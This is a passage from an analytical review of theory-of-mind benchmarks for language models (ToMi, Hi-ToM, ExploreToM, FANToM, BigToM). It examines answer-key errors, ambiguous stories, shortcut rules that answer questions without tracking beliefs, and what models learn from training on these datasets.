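|---|---|---|
| Ella likes the suit. | Distractor | Ella |
| Ella entered the cellar. | Ella takes the "Anne" role | Ella |
| Lucas entered the cellar. | Lucas takes the "Sally" role | Lucas, Ella |
| Benjamin entered the porch. | Distractor | Benjamin |
| The boots is in the cupboard. | Starting location | Ella, Lucas |
| The cupboard is in the cellar. | Added in the corrected version | Ella, Lucas |
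| Lucas exited the cellar. | Lucas stops seeing the boots | Lucas, Ella |
| Benjamin exited the porch. | Distractor | Benjamin |
| Ella likes the sweatshirt. | Distractor | Ella |
| Lucas entered the porch. | Lucas goes to the other room | Lucas |
| Ella moved the boots to the pantry. | The move | Ella |
| The pantry is in the cellar. | Added in the corrected version | Ella |

ToMi's question types give six questions about this story. It counts a belief question as "true belief" if the answer matches reality.

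| Question | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the boots really? | Reality | Pantry |
| Where were the boots at the beginning? | Memory | Cupboard |
| Where will Ella look for the boots? | First-order, true belief | Pantry |
| Where will Lucas look for the boots? | First-order, false belief | Cupboard |
| Where does Ella think Lucas will look? | Second-order, false belief | Cupboard |
| Where does Lucas think Ella will look? | Second-order, false belief | Cupboard |

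A model that always answers "cupboard" gets four of the six questions right. Le and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which counts a story as correct only if the model answers all its questions correctly, so this model scores zero.

Randomising the events didn't stop models from learning ToMi's plots. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it then answered 98.5% of ToMi questions correctly. It scored only 51%, 68% and 32% on three new plots made from the same kinds of sentence. GPT-4, without this training, scored 97% on the third plot, in which two people move an object through four containers. A high score from a model trained on ToMi is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, even if every label is right.

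### Wrong answers to second-order questions

According to Sclar and colleagues, Arodi and Cheung (2021) and Sap and colleagues (2022) had reported that the answer key is wrong for some second-order questions. In the story about the boots, Ella watched Lucas leave before she moved anything, so she should expect him to look in the cupboard. If the key had "pantry", a reader could show from the text that it was wrong.

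Some other second-order questions may have no clear answer, because the stories don't specify whether containers are open or closed. In one of the program's plots, for example, Sally leaves the room, Anne moves a hat from the basket to the box and leaves too, and Sally comes back alone. If the containers are open, Sally sees the hat in the box, and Anne, who doesn't know that Sally has returned, wrongly expects her to look in the basket. If they are closed, Sally still thinks the hat is in the basket, as Anne expects.

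Le and colleagues' program seems to treat the containers as open. No other plot it can produce leaves Anne mistaken about what Sally thinks, and the program's third category requires second-order false beliefs. Sclar and colleagues, however, describe the containers as opaque and write that a character knows the new location only if they were in the room for the move. Yet their program SymbolicToM, which records what each character knows, gives anyone who enters a room all the recorded facts about that room, and these would include the contents of the box.

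The choice may affect scores a great deal. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone answered only 64% of true-belief questions about the corrected stories correctly. When SymbolicToM selected the facts for it, GPT-4o answered all of them correctly, and four other models using SymbolicToM got at least 99.7%. They suspect that SymbolicToM helps because it turns "Where will Bob look for the celery?" into the simpler "Where is the celery?" Another possible reason is that SymbolicToM and the answer key both treat the containers as open. GPT-4o alone would then have lost marks whenever it reasonably assumed that a person can't see into a closed box. Adding a sentence such as "Sally sees the hat in the box" to the stories in which she comes back would test this.

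### Ambiguous locations

Sclar and colleagues demonstrate a different ambiguity with this story. Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and Liam is in the kitchen. A hat is in the basket. Ethan leaves the front yard and goes into the kitchen. Oliver moves the hat to the box. Where does Ethan think the hat is?

ToMi's answer is the basket. To reach it, a reader has to infer the basket's location, which the story doesn't give. Oliver entered the front yard and isn't described as leaving, so he must still be there when he moves the hat. The hat was in the basket, so the basket must be in the front yard too. Ethan was in the front yard at the start, so he saw the hat in the basket. He was in the kitchen when Oliver moved it, so he still thinks the hat is in the basket.

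This reasoning relies on an unstated convention in ToMi that nobody changes rooms unless a sentence reports it. The convention has little to do with theory of mind, and ordinary knowledge can override it. Sclar and colleagues replaced the hat with an apple and the box with a pantry, and changed nothing else. Since pantries are usually in or near kitchens, a reader may picture Oliver carrying the apple into the kitchen, where Ethan would see him put it away. On that reading, Ethan thinks the apple is in the pantry. The answer key still gives "basket" because the program doesn't account for what the nouns mean.

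The researchers recruited 20 people online and gave them the story with one pair of nouns or the other. With the hat and the box, 80% chose ToMi's answer, but with the apple and the pantry only 20% did. The sample is small and the test covers a single story, but even if only ten people saw each version, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time.

Sclar and colleagues repaired such stories by automatically inserting a sentence that gives the container's location after each sentence that places or moves an object. "The basket is in the front yard" follows the sentence about the apple, and "The pantry is in the front yard" follows the move. The reader then knows that Ethan saw the apple in the basket and that the move took place somewhere he couldn't see. To answer correctly, the reader must accept the odd fact that the pantry is in a front yard, but no longer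 has to guess it. Sclar and colleagues don't report whether people agreed with the answer key more often after the repair.

### What wrong labels do to a ranking

If the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 50 questions, a perfect reasoner will answer every question correctly but score only 95%.

A weaker model gets 930 of the 950 correctly labelled questions right. On the other 50, it gives the key's wrong answer 40 times and the true answer 10 times. It gets credit for 930 + 40 = 970 answers, or 97%, although only 940 of its answers are correct. It therefore scores two percentage points higher than the perfect reasoner, despite being six points less accurate.

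In general, let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *p* the model's accuracy on correctly labelled questions, and *q* the share of wrong labels that it reproduces. The model scores (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*. The perfect reasoner scores 1 − *e*, so the weaker model ranks higher whenever *eq* is greater than (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*). The table below gives the result for a model that reproduces every wrong label.

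| Share of wrong labels | Perfect reasoner's score | Accuracy on correct labels above which the copier ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 75.0% |

A model may reproduce wrong labels because it memorised the answer key, trained on other stories from the same program that contain the same errors, or follows a crude rule that happens to give the key's wrong answers. Mistakes unrelated to the key's errors don't help in this way. If there are two possible answers and 5% of labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time on every kind of item scores 86%, compared with 95% for a perfect reasoner.

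Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between question types when they are concentrated in one type. If a third of the questions are second-order and all the wrong labels are among them, an overall error rate of 5% means that 15% of second-order questions are mislabelled. A perfect reasoner would then score 85% on those questions and 100% on the rest, and would appear to have some trouble with nested beliefs.

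Sclar and colleagues don't report how many labels they changed, so nobody can put ToMi's actual error rate into their formula. They also don't give the same model's scores before and after the correction, so its effect on scores is unknown. The correction made older results harder to compare, too. Many stories in the corrected version no longer have all six question types, so Jung and colleagues dropped joint accuracy and scored each question separately.

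### Annotation errors and paraphrases

Jung and colleagues used the corrected stories to build Percept-ToMi, which adds a list of who perceives each event. They wanted to test separately whether models can work out who saw what and whether they can infer beliefs from it. They took 150 story-question pairs for each of four types of belief question and used SymbolicToM to generate the lists. When they checked 50 of the results by hand, they found two recurring errors.

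One error involved sentences about opinions. For "Olivia loves the skirt", SymbolicToM listed everyone in the room as knowing this, although Olivia hadn't told anyone. Jung and colleagues changed the list to Olivia alone. The other error was a side effect of Sclar and colleagues' repair. In "The slacks is in the pantry. The pantry is in the master bedroom", SymbolicToM processed the first sentence before it had the pantry's location, so it listed nobody as seeing the slacks. Jung and colleagues gave the first sentence the same list as the second.

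These errors were in the new lists, not in ToMi's answer key, and Jung and colleagues corrected them throughout the dataset. Checking 50 items is a good way to find an error that a program makes on every sentence of a certain kind, but it can easily miss a rare error. An error that affects 2% of items has a 36% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 50.

Sclar and colleagues also made ParaphrasedToMi, which replaces ToMi's fixed wording with varied phrasings. GPT-3 wrote the alternatives and the researchers removed incorrect ones, which left, for example, 21 ways to say that someone enters a room and 18 to say that someone moves an object. On this version, the average score of Textual Time Travel, a network Arodi and Cheung had designed for theory-of-mind tasks, fell 54 points from 92.3%. The GPT-3 model trained on ToMi lost 40 points on false-belief questions but hardly any on the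 others. Scores also fell considerably for models that had not been trained on ToMi.

The trained GPT-3's drops in score are the most informative. If the new phrasings had just been hard to understand, it should have done worse on the reality and memory questions too. Its success on false-belief questions apparently depended on ToMi's exact wording.

Some of the paraphrases change the meaning, however. The list of ways to say that someone entered a room includes "approached the kitchen" and "came by the kitchen", but someone who only approaches a kitchen may not see what is in it. If the program picks phrasings with equal probability, at least one of the first two entrances will use "approached" in about 9% of stories. Part of the fall in scores may therefore reflect new ambiguities, which would affect belief questions most because only those depend on who saw what.

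### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores, at least on false-belief questions in English. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated a sample of 300 ToMi stories into Chinese, German, French and Japanese to compare models across languages. The table shows some of their English results alongside earlier ones from the corrected version. The GPT-4 figures average its first- and second-order scores.

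| Model | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.5% | 68.5% | Sclar and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.4% | 27.7% | Jung and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4% | 80.3% | Jung and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 90.4% | Jung and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, later version | not tested | 94.2% | Chan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 | not tested | 94.2% | Chan and colleagues |
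| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 96.8% | Chan and colleagues |
| Qwen3 235B, told to think step by step | not tested | 99.7% | Chan and colleagues |

The missing figures matter more than the high scores, because a simple rule could produce those. Each ToMi story has one object, two containers and one move, so the answer to a false-belief question is always the first container. A model could get full marks on Chan and colleagues' belief questions by naming the first container whenever a question asks what someone thinks or where they will look. It could answer the reality questions by naming the container the object is in now, and the models in the last four rows all scored at least 99.7% on these. Such a rule is plausible, since Rivière and colleagues found that the word "thinks" pushed some models towards the old location in similar passages. The rule would fail on true-belief questions, on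 which the earlier results are much weaker.

Overall averages can hide the same problem. Claude 3 Sonnet tended to name the object's real location, while Llama 3 tended to name the old one. The corrected test set has 2,793 true-belief questions and 1,210 false-belief ones, so a model that always named the real location would score 70%. At the rates in the table, Claude would score about 71% on the full set and Llama about 56%, but with equal numbers of each question type, Llama would score 63% and Claude 59%.

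Qwen3 disagreed with the answer key on only one of the 347 English belief questions. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect reasoner would have disagreed about 17 times. So either this sample contains very few wrong labels, or the model reproduces them.

It could reproduce them if it had trained on ToMi, and there is evidence that other models have. Chan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in English for an example from ToMi, 100 times each. Human checkers judged that GPT-4o's output matched ToMi material 36 times and DeepSeek R1's 30 times. When the researchers supplied the first sentence from each of 100 stories and asked for the next one exactly as it appears in the dataset, GPT-4o succeeded 12 times and DeepSeek R1 10 times. The same tests produced no matches for two newer benchmarks. ToMi's sentences are so regular that a model that had learned only the templates might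 sometimes produce a match, so these counts probably overstate verbatim memorization, but they leave little doubt that both models have learned the format.

The Chinese results look more like a fault in the test. DeepSeek R1 answered every second-order question correctly in Chinese but only 62% of the first-order ones. GPT-4o, when told to think step by step, also scored 62% on first-order questions, and Llama 3.3 scored 61%. Chan and colleagues suggest contamination and cultural differences as general reasons why scores vary between languages, but neither explains well why a model would miss so many of the simpler questions while getting all the nested ones right. A problem with the wording or labels of the Chinese first-order items would explain this, as well as why three different models scored nearly the same. The problem can't limit every model to about 62%, since Qwen3 reached 78%.

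Models released since mid-2025 have almost no room to improve on ToMi's English false-belief questions, so in 2026 those questions are of little use for ranking the strongest models. A high score can still support the modest claim that a model can follow who was in which room in a short, plainly worded story and can answer from what a given character witnessed. To support that claim, the score has to come from the repaired text and include true-belief questions about similar stories, which the 2025 figures don't include.

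## Hi-ToM and rules that answer without tracking beliefs

ToMi's questions stop at the second order. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of generated story with questions up to the fourth order, such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks the pear is?" The published version lists Wu before He, so later papers often cite the benchmark, Hi-ToM, as Wu, He and colleagues.

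The way Hi-ToM's program writes its stories can make an answer easier to predict as the question names more people. Even a question that nests four people's beliefs may therefore be answerable without careful reasoning.

### Five characters who leave in turn

Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. In each chapter, characters enter a room where an object is in a container. They leave one at a time, and each may move the object before going. Anyone still in the room sees the move.

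In one of He and colleagues' examples, a pear starts in a red treasure chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and Benjamin leave without touching it. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella puts it back in the chest and leaves.

| Order of leaving | Where the pear is at that moment |
|---|---|
| Emma | Blue suitcase |
| Charlotte | Blue suitcase |
| Benjamin | Blue suitcase |
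| Aiden | Blue crate |
| Isabella | Red treasure chest |

Every story comes with five questions. The "zeroth-order" question asks where the pear really is. The next might ask where Benjamin thinks it is, and the one after that where Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks it is. The questions continue this way up to four characters, whom the program picks at random.

In half of the stories, characters also make deceptive claims after leaving the room, either to everyone or to one person in private. For example, Aiden tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer. Each story has a note with the rule that a listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin left before Aiden, so they now think the pear is in the drawer. Isabella left after him, so she doesn't believe him. Aiden himself still thinks the pear is in the crate.

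This convention makes some sense, because the person who left later may have newer information. But the same note says that everyone tends to lie, which would give real listeners a reason to doubt Aiden. Answers that reflect this doubt lose marks, so these questions partly test whether a model can follow an artificial rule.

### The original results

He et al. (2023) tested four models on Hi-ToM. GPT-4 averaged 59%, Claude-instant 46%, Guanaco 65B 32% and GPT-3.5-turbo 31.5%. The questions were somewhat harder when the stories included claims. When GPT-4 gave only an answer, it scored 60% without claims and 56% with them.

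Asking the models to think step by step raised GPT-4's average by less than two points, and He and colleagues conclude that this prompting helps little. In their sample prompt, however, they instruct the model to answer first and explain afterwards. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation after the answer can't improve it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

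The best-known finding is that joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect on zeroth-order questions to nearly zero on fourth-order ones. Joint accuracy here counts an answer as correct only if the model also got every lower-order question about that story right, so it would fall even if all the questions were equally hard. A model with an independent 60% chance on each question would get all five right only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Ordinary accuracy also fell, but GPT-4 stayed above 20% on fourth-order questions.

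Whether 20% is better than guessing depends on which options the guesser considers. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which still uses Hi-ToM, gives chance as 6.7% because each question has 15 options. But in He and colleagues' sample prompt, only three of the 15 containers appear in the story, so someone who guessed among those three would be right a third of the time.

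GPT-4 gave the same answer to the second-order question as to the first-order one 72.4% of the time, although the correct answers matched in only 30.9% of cases. Its fourth-order answers matched its first-order ones 59.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the correct answers. GPT-4 seems often to have replaced a nested question with a simpler one. This is a real weakness, and Hi-ToM could reveal it because the nested and simpler questions usually have different correct answers.

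### An automated search for shortcuts

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave a model further training on Hi-ToM. Oddly, it then got more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions right, but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones. Its written reasoning was also poor. When asked what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, it worked out what Jack had seen and ignored Nathan and Emma.

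This led them to check eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts, using two tests. For the first, a language model reads a small sample of questions with their answers and proposes rules, such as "choose the last container mentioned". The researchers code each rule as a short program and run it on held-out questions, which the model hasn't seen. The rule's accuracy is

*A*(*h*) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**(*h*(*x*) = *y*)

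where *N* is the number of held-out questions, *x* is a story with its question, *h*(*x*) is the rule's answer and *y* is the correct one. The term **1**(…) equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The baseline *A*₀ is whichever is higher, the accuracy of random guessing or that of always giving the commonest answer. A rule counts as a plausible shortcut if

*A*(*h*) − *A*₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference is statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues repeat the search three times, and a single successful rule is enough to flag a dataset.

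The 0.2 margin is harder to reach in some formats than in others. A rule needs only about 27% accuracy when there are 15 equally common answers, but 70% when there are two. If one answer is correct more than 80% of the time, no rule can reach the threshold, even though the dataset is then very easy to guess. The test also doesn't settle whether a successful rule is a shortcut or a concise form of the intended reasoning, the same question raised by the last-seen rule for Sally-Anne stories.

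The second test looks for surface clues, such as how many words an option shares with the story or how long the option is. It measures mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature *Z* reduces uncertainty about whether an option is correct, *Y*:

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *y*) log ( *p*(*z*, *y*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*y*)) )

The sum runs over all combinations of values of *Z* and *Y*. Dividing it by the entropy of *Y*, the total uncertainty about correctness, gives a score from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues average this score over the features and flag a dataset if the average is at least 0.15.

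If half the options are correct, a feature that identifies correctness 70% of the time scores 0.12, and one that does so 75% of the time scores 0.19. Averaging can hide a strong clue. A feature that identifies correctness every time scores 1, but averaging it with six useless features gives only 0.14, which is below the threshold, though the first test might still detect the feature.

Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM, but none in OpenToM, in the conversation benchmark ToMATO, or in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, which combine text with video. They suggest that questions answerable by state tracking alone are especially prone to shortcuts and that questions about intentions are more resistant. They acknowledge that their search may have missed shortcuts in the datasets that passed.

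### Where the Hi-ToM rule and full reasoning part

The rule reported for Hi-ToM is to name the object's location when the "outermost" character, the one the question names first, leaves. Following this rule reportedly gives the correct answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

The pear story, without Aiden's claim, can be used to ask where Charlotte thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. The correct answer is the blue suitcase. The pear was there when Charlotte left, and Aiden and Isabella were still in the room. Charlotte doesn't know about the later moves, so she has no reason to think Aiden thinks Isabella believes it is anywhere else. The rule gives the same answer because the pear was in the blue suitcase when Charlotte left.

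With the order reversed, the question is where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is. Charlotte left when the pear was in the suitcase. Aiden saw her leave, and Isabella saw that Aiden was there, so Isabella knows that Aiden expects Charlotte to think it is still in the suitcase, which is again the correct answer. But the pear was in the red treasure chest when Isabella left, so the rule gives the wrong answer.

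The two questions have the same answer because both depend on Charlotte, who left before the other two. In a one-chapter story without claims, the answer to a nested question is always where the object was when the first of the characters named in the question left. Everyone in the room saw the same events up to that point. The character who left first knows nothing of what happened later, and the others know that this character doesn't know.

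The reported rule should therefore fail often. The middle column of the table below gives its expected accuracy if the program picks characters at random and each has an even chance of moving the object before leaving. The right-hand column is for a cruder rule, which ignores the names in the question and answers with the object's location at the time the first of the five characters left. The figures cover one-chapter stories without claims and would rise slightly if characters sometimes moved the object back to an earlier place.

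| Order of question | Location when the outermost character left | Location when anyone first left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 39% |
| Second | 65% | 61% |
| Third | 51% | 78% |
| Fourth | 43% | 90% |

A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so four times out of five it includes the first to leave, and the crude rule is right. Otherwise the answer depends on the second to leave. Half the time that character doesn't move the object, and the rule is right again. This gives the 90% accuracy, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

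On these assumptions, the reported rule should do worst on fourth-order questions, yet Zhong and colleagues report 99%. As worded, the rule also ignores the claims in half of the stories. Their program may differ from its one-line description, or the stories may be less random than He and colleagues' account implies. A rule based on the first *named* character to leave would fit the high scores better, although the claims should still lead to some errors.

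The rule's wording is also unclear for longer stories. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a three-chapter example with a question about where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is. The answer key has "blue pantry". Full reasoning gives the same answer, because Chloe was in the room only in the first chapter and left while the tangerine was in the pantry. Oliver leaves the room three times. The tangerine is in the pantry the first two times and in a red drawer the third, so the rule gives the right answer if it uses his first departure but not if it uses his last. But for a simple question about where Oliver thinks the tangerine is, only his last departure gives the right answer.

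Despite this problem with the reported rule, the cruder rule supports Zhong and colleagues' main point. It ignores whose beliefs the question is about, yet it should do better as the question becomes more deeply nested. Hi-ToM reports that correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the four quarters of the story, but this check pooled questions of all orders, so it could miss a tendency for fourth-order answers to come early.

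A dataset can contain a shortcut that a model doesn't use. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 69% on Hi-ToM overall and 46% on newly generated fourth-order questions. A model that relied on a nearly perfect rule would have scored much higher. Separately scoring the questions that a rule gets wrong, such as the one about Isabella, Aiden and Charlotte, would test more directly whether a model uses that rule.

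### The rules for ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM

For ToMi, Zhong and colleagues report two rules. If a question contains "really" or "now", the answer is the last container the object was in. If it contains "beginning", the answer is the first container mentioned. The first rule is right 100% of the time and the second 98% of the time.

Both rules work on the earlier story about Ella, Lucas and the boots, but they answer only the reality and memory questions. These questions are controls, meant to be answered by following the object without reasoning about beliefs.

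Zhong and colleagues also say that the two rules "alone" reach 75% on ToMi as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's design, because only two of ToMi's six question types are control questions, so the rules can answer about a third of the questions. Guessing between the two containers on the rest would bring the total to about 66%. Reaching 75% requires a further rule for belief questions, which would be the important one. The stronger evidence of a shortcut in ToMi is that, as described earlier, the answer to every false-belief question is the first container.

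FANToM consists of conversations that some characters partly miss. One of Zhong and colleagues' rules answers "Does Bob know …?" questions with "yes" whenever Bob's name appears in the shorter excerpt of the conversation supplied with the question, and it is right 85% of the time. If the relevant fact comes up in that excerpt, the rule amounts to assuming that people know what they were there to hear, which is a large part of what the question is about. But the rule ignores whether Bob arrived late or whether someone only mentioned him.

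The other FANToM rule is a clearer flaw. In factual questions with two options, an option containing the words "does not provide" is always wrong. These are also control questions, but a model that recognizes this wording could pass them without reading the conversation.

ExploreToM is a more surprising case, because Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed it to be difficult. Their paper, *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, describes a program that builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After each action, the program updates a record of what is true and what every character believes, and it takes the answer key from that record. Characters can also watch in secret or miss something because they are distracted, so Hi-ToM's assumption that everyone knows who saw what does not hold.

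The program then searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong, favoring partial stories *s* with a low score *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*). The term *g* is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and *h* is lower when more of the sampled continuations meet the researchers' requirements, such as having a certain number of people. For some combinations of actions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's was 0%. These figures show that such stories exist, but they don't measure how often a model would fail on ordinary stories, because the search selects stories that the model gets wrong.

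According to Zhong and colleagues, two simple rules nevertheless do well on ExploreToM. The first answers questions about rooms by naming the only room in the story, or the most prominent one. It covers 58% of the dataset and is right 98% of the time. The second answers questions about containers by naming the one mentioned last. It covers the other 42% and is right 72% of the time. Together, the rules answer 87% of the questions correctly (0.58 × 98% + 0.42 × 72%). Adding a rule for questions about the beginning of the story raises this to 91%.

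These percentages can't describe the whole published dataset. Lu and colleagues report that 22% of ExploreToM's questions have the correct answer "yes" and 4% have "no", which leaves at most 74% for questions about rooms and containers. Zhong and colleagues probably left out the yes/no questions. Those have a shortcut too, since always answering "yes" would be right about 85% of the time.

Lu and colleagues' example shows why the container rule works. Brody puts a typewriter in a cardboard box, and Evelyn later moves it to a plastic storage bin. The question is where Evelyn will search for it. The rule gives the bin, the last container mentioned, which is correct because Evelyn put the typewriter there herself. The rule would fail if the question were about someone who had left before she moved it. Its 72% accuracy suggests that many of the container questions are about people who know where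 the object is. In the ExploreToM paper, Sclar and colleagues test for this by calling a question "interesting" only if its answer would change if the question were about someone else.

GPT-4o scored 67% on the sample of ExploreToM questions that Lu and colleagues used, while the rules scored 87%. This may be partly because ExploreToM's search looks for stories that models get wrong. These can include stories where the obvious answer is right, which a crude rule handles easily but a model can get wrong if it treats every story as involving a false belief.

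### What a model learns from training on shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts matter when models are trained on these datasets. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with three and seven billion parameters (3B and 7B), on ExploreToM and then tested them on Hi-ToM as well. The three training methods were supervised tuning, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning without it. Supervised tuning shows the model questions with the correct answers, while reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones.

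| Training on ExploreToM | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All six trained models improved greatly on ExploreToM but got worse on Hi-ToM. Zhong and colleagues conclude that training on data with shortcuts harms generalisation and gives "a false sense of ToM".

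Hi-ToM is an awkward test of whether a model has become worse at theory of mind, because the researchers who used it had themselves flagged it as possibly solvable by a shortcut. A lower score may only mean that the model has learned a habit that suits one set of stories and not the other. For example, naming the last container works fairly well on ExploreToM but is usually wrong for deeply nested Hi-ToM questions, whose answers tend to come early in the story.

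The experiment is still informative, because shortcuts in Hi-ToM wouldn't explain a lack of improvement. A model that had learned to work out who saw what should have done better on Hi-ToM, even if shortcuts could also produce correct answers. The trained models didn't improve, which is good evidence that their gains on ExploreToM weren't a general improvement in belief tracking. Hi-ToM's length and odd rules about trust may have lowered their scores, but the models faced the same difficulties before training.

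Zhong and colleagues also had other language models grade the written reasoning on ExploreToM. After reinforcement learning, the grade for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, while the grade for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. They explain that faithfulness rose because a model using a shortcut writes very little, so it has few opportunities to invent facts.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, had already found a similar drop. Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM alone lowered the 7B model's Hi-ToM score from 44.4% to 37.1%, with the largest fall on fourth-order questions.

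They also trained models on Hi-ToM questions of particular orders. The last row of the table repeats the estimates for the crude rule, which answers with the object's location at the moment someone first left the room.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
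| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| *Crude rule (estimate)* | *39%* | *61%* | *78%* | *90%* |

The model trained only on the first three orders did best on the fourth. Sarangi and Salam argue that a model with theory of mind should do worse as the nesting gets deeper, so this one must have exploited some regularity in the stories. They don't say what the regularity is.

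The model trained only on fourth-order questions could plausibly have learned the crude rule. It became much worse at first-order questions, and its scores on all four orders are within nine points of the estimates for that rule. A model that always named an early location would produce this pattern. The match isn't proof, because the estimates leave out claims and longer stories, and other ways of answering might produce similar scores. Checking this model's answers where the crude rule is wrong would settle the question.

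The models' gains didn't carry over to other benchmarks. Sarangi and Salam trained models on various combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, and all of them scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. Training on FANToM's yes/no questions raised the score on that format to 91.5%, but didn't improve scores on questions that ask for a list of the characters who know a fact. Both kinds of question are about the same conversations, so unfamiliar stories can't explain the failure.

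### Why studies of training disagree

Lu and colleagues found better transfer. They trained models with 0.5B to 7B parameters on ExploreToM questions and Hi-ToM-style questions up to the third order. After reinforcement learning, even the smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 24% to 86%. Supervised training also raised the 7B model's score on ToMi from 55% to 81%, although ToMi wasn't in the training data.

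The results probably differ because the studies tested different things. Hi-ToM and ToMi both grew out of Nematzadeh and colleagues' stories about moved objects, so a habit learned from one can easily help with the other. OpenToM's stories and questions are less similar. Lu and colleagues' results therefore show that the training generalises to new questions of a familiar kind, which is compatible with its failure to generalise further in Sarangi and Salam's experiment.

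Lu and colleagues doubt that the benchmarks require explicit reasoning. Supervised training on the answers alone did about as well as reinforcement learning, and often better. With reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%, while its responses became 88% shorter. These models may still have been tracking beliefs, since a network can do some of this without it appearing in the output, but short or missing explanations give researchers little evidence of it.

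One of Lu and colleagues' larger models did learn to write useful reasoning. When they gave its reasoning on fourth-order questions to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 92%, and it was still 77% when they removed the final conclusion. This suggests that the text contained helpful steps, although an earlier sentence may sometimes have revealed the answer. Apparently, one model can do well on this benchmark through useful reasoning and another through something much less like it, and the score doesn't show which method a model used.

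Zhong and colleagues argue that Lu and colleagues favored supervised training because they used flawed datasets. On OpenToM, which passed Zhong and colleagues' audit, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did better. A 7B model trained and tested on that dataset reached 89% with this method, 83% with supervised training and 79% with reinforcement learning alone.

High scores on the dataset a model trained on could still come from shortcuts that the audit missed. Zhong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 change a few words in each story so that the correct answer flipped, for example by changing "like" to "dislike". The supervised model's score fell by 17 points to 66%, while the model trained to reason fell by only 8 points to 81%. From the scores before and after, they calculate the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that the model also got right after the change:

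(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before

This gives 79% for the model trained to reason and 59% for the supervised one. The difference is fairly strong evidence that the first model relied more on the details that determine the answer, at least in stories like those it was trained on.

The evidence for wider generalisation is weaker. After training on OpenToM, the reasoning model improved from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO. Zhong and colleagues had flagged ExploreToM, so the larger gain might come from a shortcut. The gain on ToMATO, which passed the audit, is under three points.

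None of these training results on unflagged data goes beyond the second order. Zhong and colleagues say they had no choice, because all the available higher-order data contain heavy shortcuts. However, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) introduces another higher-order benchmark, with questions from the second to the sixth order, and compares models with adults. It pairs these questions with factual ones of similar grammatical complexity, which helps separate difficulty with nested mental states from difficulty with long, nested sentences. This benchmark was not among the eight datasets in the audit, so the same search for rules would be a natural next test for it.

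## BigToM and stories written by a language model

The programs that generate ToMi and Hi-ToM build their stories from a few fixed sentences, so all the stories are about moved objects. BigToM's stories range from pearl diving to coffee-making because a language model wrote them. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) wanted this variety while keeping the matched versions that make a false-belief test interpretable. They produced 5,000 questions from 200 stories, each with 25 versions.

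### One story and six questions

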